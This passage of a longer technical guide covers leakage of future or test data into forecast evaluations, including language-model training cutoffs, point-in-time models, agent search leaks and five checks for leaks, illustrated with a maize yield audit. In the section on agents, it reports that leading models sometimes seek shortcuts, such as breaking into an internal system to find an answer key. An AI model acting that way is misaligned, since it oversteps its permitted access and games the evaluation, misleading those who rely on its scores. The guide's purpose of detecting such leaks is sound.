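| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
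| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |

The three standard models lost 15 to 22 points. The Pitinf models, a family of commercial point-in-time models, have a cutoff of January 2020, before both periods, and their results hardly changed.

The first four rows are a reason for caution, because those strategies have no memory and their results still changed by between −10.8 and +9.9 points. The choice of periods alone can therefore produce a loss of about 10 points. The standard models lost more than that, but the test covered only five shares and one pair of periods, with monthly decisions. DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff also falls in July 2024, the first month of the supposedly clean period.

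Sarkar and Vafa make the general point that outcomes may be harder to predict in one period than in another. Scores can therefore drop after the cutoff without a leak, or stay similar despite one. The comparison is more convincing when point-in-time models and simple baselines are also tested on both periods, as they were here.

### When later training data make forecasts worse

Chen and colleagues tested whether training on future data improves forecasts, and mostly found the opposite. They studied numerical models, which take a series of past returns and predict the next values. Another team had trained five such models, three Chronos and two TimesFM, from scratch for every year-end, each time on all daily company returns up to that date. Chen and colleagues could therefore repeat the same forecast with the same inputs and change only the training cutoff.

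The models forecast the average monthly return of the US stock market over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. For a forecast in year T, each model's point-in-time version was trained on data up to the end of year T − 1. Chen and colleagues compared its squared error with the average for the versions trained up to the end of T, T + 1 and T + 2. The point-in-time version had the lower error in 18 of the 20 comparisons (five models at four horizons). In a simulated portfolio based on the one-month forecasts, using the later versions instead cost the investor the equivalent of 1.77 percentage points of return a year.

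The result depended on the training data. The next table shows how much the later versions reduced the squared error compared with the point-in-time version, as a percentage of the error from always forecasting the historical average. Negative numbers mean the later versions did worse.

| Training data | US market: median effect | US market: later versions better | 13 other markets: median effect | 13 other markets: later versions better |
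|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
| Companies worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
| Worldwide, plus common factors behind returns | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

To see how more information can hurt, let e be the error of the point-in-time forecast (outcome minus forecast) and D the change that the later version makes to it. The squared error then falls by

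e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D².

The first term is positive when the change goes in the right direction. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the change, regardless of direction. Let r be the typical size of D relative to e, and let κ measure how well D and e align, from −1 to 1. On average, the change helps only if κ > r/2.

For the US-trained models, r was 0.273, so κ had to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014. The later versions changed the forecasts substantially, but in directions almost unrelated to the errors that needed correcting. By comparison, the version trained only up to T − 2 had a κ of 0.136 against a threshold of 0.133, so it was about as good as the point-in-time version.

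Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss may arise because relationships learned from later markets fit earlier ones badly. That could apply to the versions trained up to T + 1 or T + 2, but the error had already risen by 5.65 points when training was extended from T − 1 to T, the year being forecast. Extending it from T − 2 to T − 1 had lowered the error by 0.72 points. Why the error starts to rise at T is still an open question.

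The 18 wins are also far from independent, since they all come from the same 252 months of one market. Chen and colleagues plotted 24 separate estimates for two of the models. Eight were clearly negative and none were clearly positive.

Other research has found gains. Gao and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate where recall was high. *DatedGPT*, a 2026 study of financial language models that Chen and colleagues themselves cite, measured a benefit from later training data. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

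The most important difference is probably that language models can look up outcomes by name and date. News archives state outcomes next to both, so a prompt about Kodak on 29 July 2020 contains the details needed to retrieve the right one. The numerical models received a series of returns with no name attached. They had also been trained on daily returns of single companies, whereas the test used monthly returns of whole markets, so the test series was not in their training data. They are also much smaller, which leaves them much less room to store individual outcomes. The larger TimesFM has about 20 million parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model in Gao's study.

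The studies also differ in that Gao and colleagues compared cases with high and low recall within one model, while Chen and colleagues compared whole models. A later model could do better on a few famous events and worse on everything else. The table shows that the choice of training data can also change the sign of the difference between later and point-in-time versions, although the worldwide data produced weaker point-in-time versions in most comparisons, which made them easier for the later versions to outperform.

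Testers cannot correct for a late cutoff by subtracting a standard amount from a model's score. Chen's results show that an exposed model's score is not always an upper limit on its real accuracy. Such a score is still not valid, because a forecast that breaks the date rule is unrealistic even when breaking the rule did not improve its accuracy.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the future. In Sarkar and Vafa's tests, 6.8% of answers mentioned COVID-19 with this instruction and 12.2% without it. The instruction therefore removed just under half of the most obvious leaks, and perhaps a smaller share of the subtle ones. The models in the fake-date tests failed even though their instruction began with "IMPORTANT!!!".

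Developers can also hide names and dates so that the model can't match a case to an outcome in its training data. This often fails because the rest of the text identifies the case. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still named 70% of the companies. It named 61% when they removed product names as well. When they removed years and months from another 1,000 calls, its guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years. Longer extracts made identification easier. Hiding more would help, but it would also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately use, such as a company's industry. In a crop forecast, a district's monthly rainfall during an exceptional drought could identify the season without any date.

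Point-in-time models keep test data out of pretraining, but a test that covers 16 years needs up to 16 of them, each trained from scratch. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the existing series are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. Gao and colleagues describe one of the larger point-in-time models, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) filtered by date. If such a model scores worse than a standard one, developers can't tell how much of the gap arises because it hasn't seen the test data and how much because it is less capable.

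An early cutoff isn't quite enough either, because hindsight can enter through the selection of texts, as Sarkar and Vafa point out. If someone builds a training set from old news about companies that still exist today, it will leave out small companies that closed after a bad year. The model then learns that small companies tend to recover from bad years, even though every article predates the forecast.

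*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tries to subtract a model's memory while the model writes its answer. A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

1. Compute the logits for a prompt that contains the financial data, z_data.
2. Compute them again without the data, using an instruction chosen because it brings out remembered outcomes, z_memory.
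3. Choose the next word using (1 + α) · z_data − α · z_memory.

Suppose the logit for "buy" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "sell" in the first set, which gives "buy" a probability of 73% if those are the only options. If the gap is 2.0 in the logits from memory alone and α is 0.5, the corrected gap is 1.5 · 1.0 − 0.5 · 2.0 = 0.5, and the probability of "buy" falls to 62%. The correction strength α depends on the company and date. It rises when the prediction from memory is more confident than usual for that company, and is zero when the prediction is less confident than usual.

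In tests on five famous technology shares from 2010 to 2020, the correction cut Qwen2.5-14B's returns by an average of 45%. In 2025, after the cutoff, the correction raised the model's returns slightly. These results are consistent with the correction removing the model's memory of the earlier period, but they don't establish it, because all five shares rose enormously in that period and anything that made the model buy less would have reduced its returns. Even before the correction, the model earned less on each share than an investor who simply held it.

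A better test is whether past scores rank models correctly. Li and colleagues ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and compared that order with the 2025 order. Agreement averaged 0.779 without any remedy and 0.846 with the correction, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both simpler remedies made the ranking worse, with agreement falling to 0.547 when names were hidden and to 0.482 with a stronger instruction to ignore the future. The improvement from the correction is less certain, because it rests on 11 models and one later year and disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

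The correction roughly doubles the computation for each word and requires access to the logits. It can also damage other abilities. One model lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems when the correction was applied at the fixed strength used for general benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and acknowledge that some memory may remain.

Testing only on events after the model's release avoids the leak entirely, and it is the only one of these remedies that works for any model, but it can be slow. Daily share prices provide hundreds of outcomes a year, though not independent ones, while a maize forecast can be tested on only one new season a year. The ministry would need four years to match the size of the test on seasons 17 to 20, and it would have to keep the same model running throughout, which isn't possible if a company withdraws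 it. Context bias can also affect this test, because the model's background knowledge is fresh in the first season after release but out of date three years later.

Most developers will need to compromise. At a minimum, Sarkar and Vafa recommend separately reporting scores on data from before and after the training cutoff. Even if the later sample is too small to be conclusive, readers can then see how much of the evidence comes from it.

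### Agents that can look things up

A model whose training data ends before the test period can still find the answer if it can search for it. This matters more as developers use agents for forecasting, which are language models that run searches, open files and write code. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems of this kind and found that 50 reported a time-ordered split between training and test data. Such a split is necessary, but it does not limit what the model learned in pretraining or what the agent reads during the test.

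Eliseev and Seleznev suggest web search as a way to give a model the current context it lacks, but warn that careless use introduces its own biases, citing an example with Google's search engine from Paleka and colleagues (2025). Even when results are limited to pages dated before the forecast, they can leak later information. A page published in June may have been edited in November and still carry the June date. The order of the results can also leak information, because a search engine run today may favour pages that later events made important. For example, a search for crop problems "before July" could put an obscure early report of a plant disease at the top because that disease went on to ruin the harvest.

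Code repositories can also expose test data, because checking out an old version of a project leaves the later versions in the history. An agent asked to fix an old bug can read the change that fixed it, and an agent building a maize forecast can open a yield table added after the harvest.

Aitken and colleagues warn that leading models sometimes look for such shortcuts, for example by breaking into an internal system to find an answer key, so telling the agent not to look is weak protection here too. The developers should give the agent a fixed collection of documents saved by the forecast date, copy the old project files into a new repository without the later history, and turn off internet access. If they have no saved collection for past seasons, they can't reliably reconstruct one from today's web, so they need to test the agent live.

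### Regions that a global model has already seen

Holding out a region has the same weakness as holding out a year if someone else trained part of the model on data from the whole world. How serious this is depends on whether that training data included the region's outcomes or only its images.

AI weather models learn from records of past global weather by predicting each state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, so their training data contains the outcomes as well as the inputs. Aitken and colleagues conclude that a model trained globally up to a given year has in effect seen every place up to that year. If a company brings such a model to a new country, that country's weather from the training years isn't new data to the model. Rain gauges that nobody used in training don't help if their readings come from the same years, because they measured the same storms. Only later years or live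 forecasts provide a clean test.

A pretrained model that has seen the test data can affect a crop forecast indirectly. Suppose the maize developers have no archived weather forecasts for July of season 12 and instead run a new AI weather model on the conditions of 1 July. If the model's training data included that July, its forecast may be better than any that was possible at the time, even though its inputs include nothing after 1 July.

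Satellite models usually learn from unlabelled images, and developers add yields or crop types afterwards. In *SPEAR-NeXT*, Ranjan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 2.7 million pixels in India and another on 4.5 million in the United States, using monthly satellite and climate data from 2020 to 2024. The models learned to predict a numerical summary of each pixel's future from its past. The team then used the results for tasks such as estimating county crop yields.

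A model like this can't have memorised a region's yields, because it never received any. It may still have adapted to the look of the region's fields, soils and seasons, and so summarise them better than those of a region it had never seen. This advantage is fair under the legitimacy test when the goal is to estimate missing yields in a new region. Satellites cover that region as soon as any other, so a ministry can include its images in the training data, and a test may do the same. The region's yields, and anything derived from them, must stay out of the training data.

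For forecasts, the dates of the images matter. Ranjan and colleagues' model summarises each month using only that month and earlier ones, so its inputs include nothing from after the forecast date. But weights trained on images up to December 2024 are not point-in-time for a forecast in July 2022, which is again the difference between t and τ.

Suppose the maize developers use a satellite model trained on images of the whole world up to December of season 18, but not on yields. They train their own yield model on the eight development regions and score it in the two held-out ones.

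| Test seasons in the held-out regions | Estimating yields that nobody recorded | Forecasting on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 18 | Fair, because images of a new region are available too | Not clean, because the weights reflect images from after 1 July |
| 19 and 20 | Fair | Clean, if the inputs also stop on 1 July |

If the satellite model had also learned from yield statistics for those regions, seasons 17 and 18 would fail in both columns.

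Seeing only the test region's images may well have a small effect on the scores, since images show how crops looked and not what farmers harvested. Developers with the resources should measure the effect by training the satellite model twice, with and without those images, and comparing the final scores. The second version should include the same number of images from elsewhere to keep the amount of data equal. Ranjan and colleagues were stricter and left their test pixels out from the start. They assigned all 60 months of a pixel to the same side of the split and kept test pixels geographically apart from training pixels. Their model builds on an older one, SPEAR, and leaves its weights unchanged, so a full check would have to cover SPEAR's training data too.

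## Checking whether future or test data got in

Even when a split is defined correctly, one line of code, such as a join or a gap-filling step, can let later data in. Developers can look for such errors with five checks. They should run these checks on validation data before anyone opens the test region, so that they can fix a leak and still have unused data for the final score.

### Change the future and compare the forecasts

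If a forecast uses only what was known on its date, changing anything that came later can't affect it. Developers can test this directly.

1. Fix the random seeds and run the forecast twice on the same data. The two results must be identical, or later differences will mean nothing.
2. In the raw files, replace every value published after the forecast date with a very different one, such as another season's. Include the outcomes and any later corrections to earlier values.
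3. Rerun everything, including cleaning and training, and compare the forecasts. The scores will change anyway, because the outcomes did.
4. Repeat with the later records deleted, and do the same for every forecast date in the test.

If any forecast changes, there is a leak, and developers can trace it by restoring the inputs one at a time. Deleting records matters because a record's existence can itself leak information, for example when a script keeps only the districts that later reported a yield. A leave-one-year-out test always fails this check because it trains on later years. In that case, developers can freeze the fitted model and alter only the held-out season's later data, but this no longer checks the training step for leaks.

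Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this check on their finance pipelines, using ridge regression and the test year 2024. When they altered the later data, the clean pipeline's predictions stayed the same, but the predictions from the pipeline with centred averages changed by 3.06 on a normalised scale for the US shares and 2.41 for the Chinese shares.

In their same-day-open pipeline, the leak came from later the same day, so altering only the following days would have missed it. The team instead replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. The leaky pipeline's Sharpe ratio fell by 35.35 in the US and 20.43 in China, while the clean pipeline's changed only slightly. The test therefore has to alter all data from after the moment of the decision, which may be earlier than the end of the day on the time stamp.

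### From a check to a proof

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, turns this check into a formal property. In computer security, a program has non-interference if its secret inputs can't affect its public outputs. Fonseca treats the future as the secret. Let I and I′ be two versions of all the data that agree on everything available by date t, and let F_t be the forecast made on that date. The pipeline is free of look-ahead if

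F_t(I) = F_t(I′)

for every t and every such pair. One run of the alteration check tests a single date and a single pair. A difference disproves the property, but agreement leaves every other date and pair untested.

Fonseca's checker reads the pipeline's steps without running them. It tracks the date each value became available separately from the time the value describes, and gives each result the latest availability date among its inputs. If rainfall data arrive two weeks late, the figure for 30 June becomes available on 14 July, so June's total rainfall gets that date too, even if the total is relabelled "June". The checker accepts a forecast only if this date is no later than the forecast date, so it would reject a 1 July forecast that used June's total.

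Fonseca proves that every pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, whatever the data. The proof assumes that the stated availability dates are right and that someone has written the pipeline in Fonseca's small formal language rather than in ordinary Python. It also assumes that availability dates don't depend on the values of other data. Without that restriction, no program can certify every leak-free pipeline.

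Fonseca compared the checker with the alteration check on 53 artificial pipelines, 33 of which leaked. The checker caught every leak, while the alteration check missed 18. Fonseca had designed the leaks to be hard to detect, so the alteration check's miss rate here is not the rate to expect in practice. Some of the missed leaks affected only dates that the check skipped, and others passed through a threshold that the altered values didn't cross. Developers can reduce such misses by testing every forecast date with several large alterations. The checker, however, wrongly rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines. It doesn't look inside calculations, so it rejects even a step that subtracts a future value from itself.

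Neither method can show that a pretrained model wasn't trained on future or test data. The alteration check changes the data files but not the model's weights, so a model that has memorised a harvest makes the same forecast in both runs. The checker can't inspect the weights. Developers could enter the training cutoff as the weights' availability date, but the result would be only as reliable as the stated cutoff. They still need the recall and date tests described in the previous section, or forecasts of events after the model's release.

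### Shuffle the outcomes

Next, developers shuffle the outcomes among the cases and rerun the whole procedure. A valid model can then beat guessing only by chance. If the scores stay well above chance over many shuffles, information about the held-out outcomes is reaching the model. Selecting inputs before cross-validation causes this kind of leak, as in the pure-noise example that reached 93.3% accuracy.

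Developers have to shuffle the outcomes before the first step that uses them. If they compute each district's average yield before shuffling, the averages are still based on the original yields, and the check may miss the leak.

Even a correct shuffle test misses leaks that come only through the inputs. It won't detect August rain in a July forecast, because shuffling the yields breaks their link to the rain. It can also miss duplicates, since two copies of a case usually have different outcomes after the shuffle.

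For the maize forecast, shuffling individual yields would also destroy the differences between districts and the similarity within a season. The developers should instead subtract each district's trend, shuffle the remainders as whole seasons, and add the trend back. The model's error should then be about the same as the trend line's, or slightly higher because the model has fitted noise.

Many programs also report whether the real score beats the shuffled ones:

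p = (1 + b) / (1 + B),

where B is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them scored at least as well as the real data. A low p-value shows that the model found some relation, but not whether it was legitimate. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for finding leaks in biomedical studies, gives an example. Four versions of an analysis, from carefully guarded to deliberately leaky, all had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. In simulations with a real relation to find, 84% of the leak-free analyses had a p-value below 0.05.

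Those simulations used a shortcut that shuffles the outcomes against finished predictions instead of retraining the model. The shuffled scores then centre on chance even when data has leaked, so the shortcut can't replace a full rerun. It also found a relation in 7.8% of clean datasets that had none, slightly above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Run a leaky version on purpose

Developers can also add a known leak to a copy of the pipeline and compare the two scores. With the same folds in both versions, the inflation in repeat r of the cross-validation is

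Δᵣ = leaky scoreᵣ − guarded scoreᵣ,

and the average over repeats estimates how much that leak adds. In a small example from Korkmaz, the inputs were noise and the guarded model had an AUC of 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome as an input raised it to 0.92.

If the leaky version scores much higher, the guarded one probably doesn't have the same leak, at least not in full. If the two scores are close, either the leak is harmless or the guarded version already has it, and developers need to find out which. The comparison doesn't test for leaks that nobody thought to add.

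The guarded and leaky versions should differ in only one respect. Korkmaz's main case study predicted three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The guarded version had an AUC of 0.610 and the leaky one 0.810, but they differed in three ways. Two intermediate versions separate the effects of those differences.

| Version | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole studies held out, 100 genes selected within each fold | 0.610 | |
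| Same, but with all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Same, but with samples split at random | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Same, with three leaky inputs added | 0.810 | +0.093 |

The model did better after the first change because it had more genes, which isn't leakage. The second change is a leak if doctors will use the model on patients from new studies. Only 0.128 of the 0.200 gap therefore comes from leakage, and changing the order of the steps could alter that figure.

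The same comparison works for agents that search the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) gave a language model documents that Google had returned under a date filter. It measured the model's forecasts by Brier score, here the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The model scored 0.108 with documents that gave away the answer or nearly did, and 0.24 with leak-free documents. The leak-free score was no better than the score without search and barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so nearly all of the apparent skill in this test came from the leak.

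### Compare with simple baselines

A forecast should beat the regional mean, the trend line and, for a map, a model that uses only coordinates. If it doesn't, a high score may reflect only differences between places. Baselines also show what level of skill is plausible. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports results from the AI Weather Quest, a live contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. In autumn 2025, the bias-corrected rainfall forecasts of all six government weather centres in the comparison did worse than the climatological average. Developers should therefore be suspicious of a model that predicts rainfall a month ahead with high accuracy on past data.

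Test data can also leak into the baseline. If the baseline forecast is a district's mean over all n seasons, including the one being forecast, its error for that season is exactly (n − 1)/n times the error of the mean of the other seasons. With 20 seasons, the baseline's error is 5% too small, which makes the model's improvement over it look too small.

This check catches large leaks and useless models. It misses a leak that turns a small real lead into a slightly larger one.

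### Search for duplicates and shared groups

To find exact copies, developers can remove the ID columns and look for identical rows on both sides of the split. They should also search for repeated outcomes alone, which would have exposed the copied yields in the Punjab table. For near-copies, they can compute the cosine similarity of two rows of inputs x and y,

x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 when the rows are proportional to each other, and inspect all pairs above a threshold.

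With a similarity threshold of 0.995, Korkmaz found 21,435 near-identical pairs of cancer samples that crossed the split, even with whole studies held out. Korkmaz argues that they didn't inflate the guarded score, because copies within a study always stay on the same side. But these pairs span different studies, so the argument doesn't rule out inflation. Many of the pairs may also be unrelated patients with similar gene activity, since the count depends heavily on the threshold. A better test is to delete the training copies and compare the effect on the score with that of deleting the same number of training rows at random, as with spatial buffers.

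A table that lists which side of the split each patient, farm, weather station or season is on will show any that appear on both. It can't show overlap in groups that nobody recorded, such as fields that share an owner. An overlap matters if people will use the model on new groups of that kind, such as new patients. Repeating a faulty split many times doesn't help, as Baygin and colleagues point out, because the scores can agree closely and all be too high.

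### Forecasts registered before the outcome exists

The strongest check is to archive forecasts with someone else before the outcomes exist, because no script, agent or pretrained model can contain the outcomes at that point.

A live test also avoids leaks through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a tester in 2025 who asks a model, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the tester could know the answer only if it was "no". A forecaster could use this to infer the answer without knowing anything about her. None of the five checks would find this leak, because it comes from how the questions were selected.

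*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared live and historical scores for language models that research companies online. The historical questions all came from after the models' training cutoffs, so the main risk was that a search would find information from after the forecast date. The study tested three levels of protection: an ordinary search, a search that rejected pages published after the forecast date, and that same filtered search with a second language model removing anything that might reveal later events. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on US companies, where higher is better.

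| Task | Ordinary search | Date control | Date control and filter | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the market's reaction to an event | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.601 | 0.593 |
| Financial results not yet published | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.883 | 0.856 |
| Ranking of shares by return | 0.550 | 0.479 | 0.494 | 0.425 |

Across three models and three tasks, the average gap between historical and live scores fell from 0.120 with ordinary search to 0.062 with date control and 0.029 with the filter. This is good evidence that leaks caused much of the gap under ordinary search. The filtered historical scores were still higher than the live ones in all nine comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same events.

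A small gap between historical and live results doesn't prove that a historical test is free of leaks. The filter also rejected pages of uncertain date, some of which a forecaster could have read at the time. Losing that information may have offset the benefit of any leaks that remained. The historical and live periods each lasted only a week, so one may also have been easier to forecast than the other.

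Live tests have three main costs:

- **Delay.** If the maize model's lead over the trend line varied as little as it did in seasons 17 to 20, two harvests would give a 95% interval of ±0.45 tonnes per hectare around an average lead of 0.175. Three would give ±0.12, so the ministry would have to wait at least three years for convincing evidence of a lead.
- **Few events.** Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, describe a machine-learning model from the European weather centre ECMWF for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. They held out 2007 to 2011, which included only four sudden warmings of the stratosphere, an important source of predictability at this range. Their live test in the AI Weather Quest covered 29 weekly forecasts, and they caution that this is a small sample.
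- **Changing conditions.** The main version of the ECMWF model is designed to start from a new set of weather analyses that became available only in May 2026, three months after the live period ended. The team had entered a sister model instead. Its live scores were close to those of ECMWF's physics-based system, much as the main version's had been for 2007 to 2011, but they don't directly measure the version meant for daily use.

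Live and historical tests work best together. The historical test in the ECMWF study used a model trained on years both before and after the held-out period, which is impossible in a live test. But the five held-out years covered far more weather than the six months of live forecasts.

### An audit of the maize forecast

Suppose the maize developers have finished tuning, and the statistics office still holds the yields for seasons 17 to 20. Their model has an average error of 0.80 tonnes per hectare in validation seasons 9 to 16, compared with 0.98 for the trend line. One script contains an unnoticed leak. When cloud hides a district in an eight-day greenness image, the script fills the gap with the average of the images before and after. It does this before removing the images that were not available on 1 July.

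The last image available on 1 July covers 18 to 25 June. If it is cloudy, the script fills the gap with the average of the images for 10 to 17 June and 26 June to 3 July, but the later image was not yet complete on 1 July. If their greenness values are 0.50 and 0.70, the filled value is 0.60.

The developers start with season 16 and replace everything published after 1 July. None of the 80 forecasts changes, because late June was clear that year. They then test the other seasons. In season 14, the forecasts change in the 23 districts that had cloud from 18 to 25 June. In one of these districts, the replacement lowered the later greenness value from 0.70 to 0.30, so the filled value fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and the yield forecast fell too. When the developers restore the inputs one at a time, the differences disappear only when they restore the greenness images.

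The other four checks, run on the same faulty pipeline, would not have found the leak.

| Check | Result | Why it misses the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled seasons | Error rises to 1.00, close to the trend line's | The later images no longer match the yields |
| Leaky version with all July images | Error falls to 0.70 | It shows only that July images are informative |
| Trend line | The model leads by 0.18 | The lead is plausible |
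| Duplicates and groups | No copies, and no season on both sides | The leak is within a single row |

The developers change the script to repeat the last clear image, including in the training seasons, and retrain the model. They run the alteration check again on all eight validation seasons, and none of the 640 forecasts changes. The error is now 0.86, so the leak had accounted for a third of the model's lead over the trend line. Because they found and fixed the leak without using the test yields, seasons 17 to 20 can still serve as the final test.

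### Questions to ask of someone else's paper

Readers can't run most of these checks unless the code and raw data are public, but they can look for answers to a few questions.

- What will be new when people use the model (a year, a region or a person), and did the test hold out exactly that?
- When was each input published, and did the developers cut the data before or after computing averages and filling gaps?
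- Did they alter or delete the later data and rerun the pipeline from the raw files?
- Does the model beat a regional mean and a trend line that use only earlier years?
- How many separate seasons, regions or people does the test contain, whatever the number of rows?
- How many versions did the developers score on the test data, and who held those data?
- If any part of the model was pretrained, does its training cutoff fall before the test period?
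- Did anyone archive forecasts before the outcomes were known, and how do their scores compare with the historical ones?
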